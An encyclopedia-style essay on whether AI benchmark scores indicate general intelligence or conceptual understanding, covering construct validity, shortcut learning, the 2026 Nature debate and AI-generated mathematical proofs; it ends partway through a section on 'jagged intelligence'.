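# Whether benchmark performance indicates general intelligence or conceptual understanding

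## What benchmarks measure and what is inferred from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks or puzzles, and the result is usually a single percentage. AI systems now match or beat human experts on many benchmarks. Some people take these results as evidence of general intelligence. Others doubt that a high score shows any understanding of the subject, and a few doubt that any intelligence, human or artificial, is general.

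### How a score comes about

Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the process. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to improve these predictions. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions, to produce answers that human raters prefer and, in "reasoning" models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Earlier language systems mostly learned one job, such as translation, but LLMs turned out to handle a wide range of jobs after training on prediction alone.

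During a test, a model often runs inside other software, called a harness, which controls what information the model receives, what it retains and what it can do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM that acts in the world as a model plus a harness, which writes the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, keeps records and calls the model again until the task is finished.

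The harness, the software around a model, can change a score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the 4.9 points separating six leading models under the standard harness. The paper limits its argument to long tasks with many steps, which give the harness time to affect the result. On those tasks, a score reflects both the model and the harness, but leaderboards tend to name only the model.

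*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school word problems. The task is to give short answers to them, the metric is the percentage of answers that exactly match the key, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The percentage measures only performance on the task under that metric, so any claim about mathematical reasoning is an interpretation of it.

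### The example of Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the leading models were scoring over 90% on popular exam-style benchmarks, which left little room to tell them apart. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to build a harder benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote questions with short, checkable answers. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and discarded any that the models could answer. Some 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees refined and cut to 2,500. About a quarter are multiple choice. The rest require an exact answer, and a separate model compares each response with the stored solution.

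In that paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic released a model whose product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives a score of 74.2% "with tools".

The two numbers come from different conditions. In the 2025 tests, a model received a prompt and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. "With tools" usually means that the model can also search the web and run code. Tools added about eight points for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them in Anthropic's tests, according to a summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The testers had blocked websites known to discuss the exam. The starting point was also low partly by design, since the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day answered correctly. Neither the tools nor the low starting point explains away the rise from 8.0% to 56.8%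 without tools, which shows that models became much better at answering these questions.

Even the scoring rule involves choices, such as how to count a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an independent run in which Claude Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions.

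### The chain of inferences

Suppose a model scores 74.2%. One may infer that it can answer academic questions as well as an expert, and that it could hardly do so without grasping the concepts in them. One may then infer that a system that grasps so many subjects is generally intelligent, and that further progress of the same kind will lead to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Each of these inferences requires an assumption in addition to the score.

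Phan and colleagues write in "Humanity's Last Exam" that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest "autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

### From a score to an ability

Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, the way one can measure height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to LLM abilities. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Inferring an ability from a test score assumes that the test has construct validity.

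Evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to measure is often limited. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Where benchmark makers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues also give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would be a poor guide to how well it works with larger numbers.

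One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and a benchmark for a different ability should agree with them less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", often ranked the models as similarly as those that shared a label. One safety benchmark intended to test social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The labels are therefore unreliable guides to how the tests differ. The scores could still be meaningful, because one broad ability behind all the tests would produce the same pattern.

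A system can also reach the right answer in a way the test's makers did not foresee. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 *Science News* article by Ananya, describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense built on ambiguous pronouns. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The system must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People use what they know about trees and roofs, but a model could choose the roof because ordinary text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense to a human reader, a model called RoBERTa still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases. Shortcuts therefore contributed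 to its score, though the experiment does not show that they produced all of it. Leaked test questions in the training text can also inflate a score.

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish performance from competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts this distinction to machines, defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence but perform badly because of panic.

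Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study LLMs remember that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, but forget that it can have the ability and still fail. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. A tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, apparently because the explicit question requires the model to make a judgement about grammar as well as track it. Similarly, a reasoning model can fail a problem when a tester limits it to a few intermediate steps, but solve the same problem when allowed more.

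A generous enough reading of "ideal conditions" would excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf's grammar case avoids this problem because the extra demand is separate from the ability being tested and demonstrably lowers the score. An excuse that meets neither condition is weak. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of another problem, which is that different studies of machine cognition have different units in mind. If a model can solve a problem only when its harness supplies a calculator or a notebook, the ability belongs to the whole system.

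### From an ability to a grasp of concepts

Conceptual understanding here means grasping an idea well enough to define it, recognise it, apply it and adapt it to unfamiliar cases. A benchmark tests a few of these abilities. With people that is often enough, because a person who can explain a concept and answer good questions about it can usually do the rest. Inferring understanding from a machine's benchmark performance assumes that the same is true of machines.

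Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer observe in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) that test names such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning" presuppose that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well on the tasks. That presupposition is disputed. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, language technology researchers split about evenly over whether a model that had learned from text alone could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

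Part of that disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every language test anyone could devise but seems to have no subjective experience. Z understands on what they call a functional view, on which a system understands a task if it performs as well as a human expert. Others would deny that Z understands because they think understanding also requires consciousness.

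The dispute over benchmarks concerns understanding as a set of abilities. No test score could settle whether Z has experiences, and someone who denies that it does can still agree about everything it can do. Even on this functional view, a high score does not guarantee understanding. Goldstein and Stanovsky point out that Z cannot be a giant table of memorised answers, because a finite table would fail on some of the endless possible questions. But real benchmarks are finite, and a real model can do very well on one and still fail on the next variation of a problem, so their argument does not rule out memorisation as the source of its score.

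### From understanding to general intelligence

A system might understand chemistry, law and music and still lack general intelligence, depending on what "general" means. The word has three main uses in this debate, and a system can be general in one sense without being general in the others.

**Doing many tasks.** On this meaning a system is general if it performs well across a wide range of work. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as expected performance over a collection of tasks. With a finite list of tasks, one multiplies the system's score on each task by the weight of that task and adds up the results:

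generality = (weight of task 1 × score on task 1) + (weight of task 2 × score on task 2) + …

A system's measured generality depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. A system that scores 90% at translation and 10% at navigation has a generality of 50% if the two are weighted equally. If translation makes up nine-tenths of the tasks that matter, the same system's generality is 82%.

In one sense, a system is general if it readily learns skills it does not yet have. The AI researcher François Chollet treats this ability as the core of intelligence. He calls it skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A machine that had mastered ten thousand jobs in training but could never learn another would be highly general in what it can do but hardly general in its ability to learn. A small child is closer to the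 opposite, able to do few jobs but quick to learn new ones.

**Succeeding in any computable environment.** The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, which Dhar and colleagues quote: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Most of these environments are unlike any that a person will ever encounter.

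Inferring general intelligence from a benchmark score assumes that the tested subjects represent the full range of tasks that "general" is meant to cover. An exam with over a hundred subjects gives fair support for the inference if that range is human academic questions. It gives less support if the range includes learning, because the exam does not measure how a system acquires a skill, and very little if the range is all computable environments.

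People also often assume, without noticing, that intelligence is a hidden property that explains a model's breadth of success, though it can instead be treated as nothing more than that breadth. Dhar and colleagues call the belief in such a property "realism" and argue that evaluation can do without it. But anyone who wants to predict how a model will do on untested work needs some reason to expect its success to carry over, and a common underlying ability would be one such reason.

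### From general intelligence to superintelligence

A system that matched people in every domain would be generally intelligent in most senses, but not superintelligent. Going from general intelligence to superintelligence requires assuming that intelligence can rise well above the human level and that the gain would extend to nearly every domain of interest. But a machine could calculate a million times faster than any person and gain little at tasks that aren't limited by speed.

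This last inference, to superintelligence, does not depend on all the others. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how far an intellect exceeds humans, so a person could accept that a machine might qualify while denying that it grasps concepts as people do. Doubts about generality bear on the inference more directly than doubts about understanding, because the definition refers to virtually all domains.

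### The main views

Four views dominate the dispute. The first is that current systems already perform well enough, across enough tasks, to count as generally intelligent by any standard one would apply to a person. The second is that systems can score well without understanding the concepts in the tests. The third is that human cognitive limits, such as small memories, short lives and slow communication, are part of what makes human intelligence general, so a machine without them may lack something that its scores do not show. The fourth is that all intelligence is specialised, and people call their own general because they judge it by the tasks they happen to care about. Proponents of these views disagree about whether tests made for people work on machines, whether a model can still apply its concepts when the problem changes, and whether learning quickly matters more than already having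 many skills. They also disagree about whether many scores reflect one ability, what human limits contribute, and whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense if generality is always relative to some range of tasks.

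## The case that performance shows general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and argue that machines already have general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. An earlier essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, took the same view. It compares the chatbots of its day with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. Chen and colleagues add an account of what "general" means and of why performance is good evidence for it. Several philosophers and scientists have published replies.

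### Breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then divide it into breadth, meaning abilities across many domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. The philosopher Feser (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. A pocket calculator lacks breadth because it performs well only in arithmetic. Somebody who could chat about any subject without being able to solve problems in any of them would lack depth.

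*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their answer to how much of each is enough: "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They instead suggest judging systems by comparison with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence.

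Much of their argument concerns what general intelligence does not require. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the article, lists four such things: perfect performance, mastery of every task, a humanlike design and abilities beyond the human level. A physicist who knows no law and sometimes makes mistakes is still generally intelligent. Chen says that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence and so demand more of a machine than they would of any individual person.

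### The inference from behaviour

We never observe another person's understanding directly. When a colleague answers questions about chemistry and works out why an experiment failed, we conclude that she understands chemistry, because that explains her success better than luck or a memorised script would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way. They write that when we judge other people we do not "peer inside their heads", so we should not insist on doing so with an LLM.

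Chen and colleagues argue that no single test settles the matter, but that evidence accumulates. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. When other researchers at the same university ran one in 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading LLMs had already reached the expert tier, and few people ever reach the superhuman tier.

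Combining many kinds of evidence partly answers the worry that models rely on shortcuts. A model may do well on a pronoun test because it has learned that people repair roofs more often than trees, but that won't help it with a geometry proof. But the tests have to differ in the shortcuts they allow. If the questions on a hundred exams all resemble published text, a model might pass them all by drawing on that text, and another exam of the same kind would do little to rule this out.

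### Shortcomings that people share

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, several of them by asking whether the same shortcoming would rule out intelligence in a person. LLMs sometimes confidently assert falsehoods, but people have false memories and cognitive biases. LLMs have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people did not think him less intelligent for it. LLMs need far more examples to learn than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year.

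The chess comparison works only if general intelligence means being able to do many things. If one player takes a year to reach a given strength and another takes ten, the first has learned far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as that efficiency, so Chen and colleagues' reply will not persuade anyone who shares his definition.

Their reply about bodies is inconsistent. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, points out that they first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do and then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that involve movement. They could avoid this by relying on breadth and depth alone, since a system can have plenty of both without moving anything. But they would then have to give up the claim that such a system can do almost everything a human mind can.

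The objection that LLMs lack autonomy is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues grant that LLMs do not form independent goals, but compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a debate on a philosophy blog, replies that nobody has specified the task in a truly new situation, so a general intelligence would have to work out what was worth doing, which a system that waits for instructions leaves to its user. Another contributor answers that reasoning models already set subgoals, track them and return to them after reaching a dead end, and that companies have commercial and safety reasons for not letting models choose their own final goals. Current systems therefore have some of the ability to decide what to do. Whether the rest of that ability belongs to intelligence or to motivation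 is partly a matter of definition, and the comparison with the Oracle does not settle it.

### What predicting text requires

Critics also object that LLMs only continue text and have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen in different circumstances. A system that can tell what would change if a glass fell on a cushion instead of a stone floor has, to that extent, a model of falling glasses.

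Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a reason in 2023 to expect such models to arise from training. Training penalises an LLM according to the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in bits, the penalty is

penalty = −log₂ *p*

Sutskever's example is a detective novel in which the detective finally names the murderer. Suppose a model's familiarity with such novels narrows the choice to four suspects, each with a probability of 1/4. Its penalty is then 2 bits, while a model that had worked out the solution and gave the right name a probability of 97% would have a penalty of only 0.04 bits. Predicting the name well requires understanding the plot, and Sutskever concludes that predicting text in general well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it.

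Identifying the murderer reduces the penalty by about two bits, once, in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, while good grammar and common phrases reduce it a little on almost every token. Training can therefore greatly reduce the total penalty before the model can follow the plot. Sutskever's argument describes what a nearly perfect predictor would need, and finding out how much of this a real model has acquired requires testing it.

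Text can also omit the reasons behind what it records. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports on his blog that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He argues that this is because judges sometimes decide based on policy or political preference but cite only legal grounds in their opinions, so the real reasons are missing from the text the models are trained on. Sutskever's argument suggests a partial answer. Hidden motives affect who wins, so a good enough predictor could infer something about them from the pattern of results, though not about motives that leave no trace in the text.

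Besides training reasoning models to predict text, developers now have them practise on large numbers of problems with checkable answers and reinforce the steps that lead to correct ones. A model can learn things this way that have not appeared in any human text.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The evidence became much stronger in the months after the *Nature* article. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about distances between points in the plane, a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026)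 counts 372 major results among the manuscripts. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes results on matrix multiplication, scheduling, colouring problems and the tiling of space.

The best known of these results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems in which each of many variables is given one of several colours, and each constraint links two variables so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. Some of these problems have a colouring that satisfies 99% of the constraints, while in others no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, telling these cases apart is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the difficulty remains even if a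 poor approximation is acceptable.

A model may be able to answer an exam question by recalling the answer, or something close to it, from its training text, or by guessing if the question is multiple choice. It can't recall the answer to an open problem, because none is known. Every step of a proof must be valid, and OpenAI released the Unique Games proof with a version for Lean, software that checks each step mechanically. Generating random proofs until Lean accepts one would not work, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A system that finds a long proof must therefore have some way of telling which steps are promising.

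Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which suggests that the model did not borrow the main idea. Proofs in this area depend on schemes for encoding possible answers, and Moshkovitz says that this one is neither the familiar "long" code nor the "short" code. The closest human work, a 95-page paper on a related conjecture by Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students, also cannot have supplied the whole proof, because its result is weaker than OpenAI's. Huxiu reports that they rushed the paper out three days after Minzer heard, on September 11, that OpenAI might have a proof.

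Quanta Magazine reports that an AI discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Recalling the literature would have led the AI to the wrong answer.

Sceptics had a stronger case at the start of the year that AI was relying on recall. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, attribute early AI solutions to Erdős's problems to rapid search and recombination of known techniques. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports supports them, conceding that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it covered and that some "new" solutions were already in the literature. One contributor to the same debate saw no reason to expect LLMs ever to produce original proofs, but the Unique Games proof refutes that prediction. The proof may still combine existing ideas, as human proofs do, but combining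 them to settle a question that specialists had worked on for two decades is no longer a reason to deny intelligence.

Aaronson notes that hardly anyone yet understands the new proofs, and Moshkovitz complains that the paper is "so horribly written" that readers need AI help to get through it. That counts against the model's ability to explain its work. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what a central part of the construction achieves, it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

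These results are evidence of depth more than of breadth. Mathematics is a single domain, where a computer can check a model's work. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about others. The proofs make it very hard to explain the models' mathematics as recall, but Chen and colleagues still need the less conclusive evidence from exams, conversation and practical work to show that the models' abilities are broad.

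### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers choose a length for the conversation, say an hour of typing, and store every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. It can discuss anything, but only by looking up replies. Block concluded that the only intelligence involved is that of its programmers. Because he limits the length of the test, the set of stored conversations is finite and the machine never runs out of answers.

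Block's table would be impossibly large. If a judge types 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of words, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it does not look up whole conversations in such a table.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, considers the size of the table irrelevant because Block's point is conceptual. Once we accept that one unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he argues, we cannot define intelligence by behaviour. This is a sound objection to Chen and colleagues' informal definition, which mentions only what a system can do. It is much weaker against an inference to the best explanation, which only has to compare explanations that could be true of actual systems. A table larger than the universe could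 imitate our friends, but that doesn't make us doubt that they are intelligent.

Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can be small and still produce mostly good answers. But this argument assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Limits on storage do not rule out every rival explanation. A model too small to store the table must use regularities, but these may be regularities of text rather than facts about the world, as with the repaired roofs. It could also memorise some answers and use rough rules for the rest. Such a mixture can explain a good exam score, and probably explains part of many such scores. It is a much less plausible explanation for a long, valid proof that uses a new construction.

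### Whether it matters that we built the machine

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as equally opaque. We do not fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and we have no explanation for it other than intelligence. But engineers designed LLMs, and we know they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without appealing to understanding or intelligence.

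Bergen, one of the original article's four authors, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that we lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities arose. Knowing that training rewarded good prediction does not tell us whether a model grasps chemistry. Vannacci asks for behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain, but no physical system could pass that test once we knew enough about it. A complete neuroscience would explain everything people do in terms of cells and chemistry, but this would not show that people lack intelligence.

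Maudlin has a better argument from the same difference. An inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. He compares it to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. In terms of probability:

odds of understanding after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with understanding ÷ probability of the evidence without it)

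Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person or model that understands chemistry gives good answers 90% of the time, while a person who doesn't understand it gives them 1% of the time. Good answers then multiply the odds that a person understands chemistry by 90. A model trained on thousands of chemistry texts might give good answers 45% of the time without understanding, so its good answers would only double the odds. The same answers can therefore be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, and it isn't biased to treat them that way.

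Chen and colleagues can accept this and look for results that imitation alone would be unlikely to produce. Training on human text makes fluent conversation likely whether or not a model understands anything, so the 73% result in the Turing test is weak evidence. Such training is much less likely to enable a system without mathematical ability to produce a valid proof of an open conjecture, so the 2026 results are strong evidence even by Maudlin's standard.

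Feser rejects weighing explanations altogether. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, just as stage magicians can only simulate magic, however good the trick. No performance, including a new proof, could count against this argument, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting what the machines will be able to do. Feser also has to explain why brain cells, which respond to electrical and chemical signals, are any better placed to respond to meaning.

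### Which standard to apply

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose essay expands a second reply in *Nature*, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition. But that definition measures intelligence by degree and sets no threshold, so it cannot by itself show that current systems fall short. The essay's evidence about reliability is more relevant. In one study, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but judged them differently, remaining confident where people withheld judgement because the evidence was thin. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it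 can do.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September 3, 2026 briefing on the new GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios). Brockman believes that the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues require neither autonomy nor economic value, so they could be right even if OpenAI has not met its own definition.

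Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation is not claiming that Astra is AGI, even though the model did very well on the foundation's test of learning. It also reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is probably right, but such failures would show only that Astra doesn't match every human ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that these errors alone do not show a lack of general intelligence.

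They also deny that one can rank all minds on a single scale, because there is no neutral way to weigh the many possible goals and environments. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to Chen and colleagues, makes a similar point about the phrase "human-level intelligence", which covers a mix of related abilities. A system can be far above people in some of these and below them in others, so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could drop "human-level" and keep most of their argument, since a system can have great breadth and depth without the same strengths as a person.

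## The case that high scores are not understanding

Chen and colleagues accept that a generally intelligent machine may have different strengths from a person's. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks these differences undermine the inference from scores to understanding. A person who answers a question correctly can usually answer a similar one, but Mitchell argues that we can't yet expect this of a machine.

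In a talk summarised in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell suggested that apparent human quirks may be features that any generally intelligent system needs. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she also rejects the idea of a purely rational superintelligence without humanlike common sense.

### Understanding as a theory

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and David Krakauer compare human understanding to a scientific theory, a compact set of connected ideas that includes ideas about what causes what. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles that moved on other circles. Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Newton's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's and covers more. Astronomers can apply Newton's law to a new comet as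 well as to Mars, but they can't use the circles Ptolemy fitted to Mars to predict the comet's path.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that this kind of understanding lets people learn a concept from a few examples, apply it in unfamiliar situations and explain their reasoning. A system could instead pass a test by storing a vast number of statistical associations between words. These associations would work only on new questions that resembled old ones in the right ways.

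An early language model called BERT seems to have passed a test in this way. In one question, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted the argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. People answer by drawing on what they know about crime, age and voting rights. BERT did almost as well as people, but researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When they altered the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as someone guessing. Shortcuts therefore explained nearly all of BERT's score on this test, compared with part of RoBERTa's score on the pronoun test described earlier.

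### From narrow success to general intelligence

People often describe success on one task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

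A benchmark score can keep rising until the method behind it reaches its limit, without showing beforehand that the limit exists. Similarly, a monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch, but measuring its height doesn't show that the route ends at the top of the tree.

Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, which he said broke the supposed "continuum of steady incremental progress" (quoted in lecture slides by Mitchell, 2022). For Mitchell, common sense includes the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" from rules that specialists wrote down. These programs often failed in new situations because the rules left out the common sense that the specialists also relied on.

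Mitchell thinks people also misjudge which tasks are difficult. Holding a conversation or walking along a crowded pavement feels easy to us, while chess feels hard, but machines mastered chess first. The names of programs and tests can mislead people too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same kind of objection to test names such as "reading comprehension".

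She had already listed "solving complex mathematical problems" among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines, so she could accept the mathematical proofs of 2026 and still deny that they bring general intelligence closer. However, she had also listed conversation among the hardest tasks, and LLMs are now good at it.

The monkey comparison shows how progress can mislead us, but not which methods will fail. It fits Deep Blue well, because its chess skill was no use for anything else, but it fits LLMs less well, because the same training improved them at many tasks at once. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* agrees that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that GPT-3 was already "kinda general".

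The best evidence for this reply is few-shot learning. When a prompt includes a few worked examples of a task, the model will often do the next one correctly without further training. Mitchell and Krakauer associate learning from a few examples with understanding, so getting better at it is progress by their own standard.

However, a few pairs of English and French sentences may teach the model something, or may only indicate which of its existing skills to use. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says LLMs are "trained on everything", so in some sense "they don't have to transfer anything". Few-shot learning is better evidence of generality when the task is unlike anything in the training text, but outsiders rarely know what that text contains.

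### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's most recent essay on the subject is *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The title refers to a profile of abilities in which success on one task poorly predicts success on a similar one. A model may solve advanced mathematics problems but fail an elementary one, for instance when someone adds an irrelevant detail. It may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the question is reworded, or write a confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. People make mistakes too, but their skills are usually a better guide to what else they can do. Mitchell writes that the models' strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed".

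Jaggedness is easier to explain if some correct answers come from the wrong process. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A 2018 paper reported that the network was highly accurate but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions but not benign ones.

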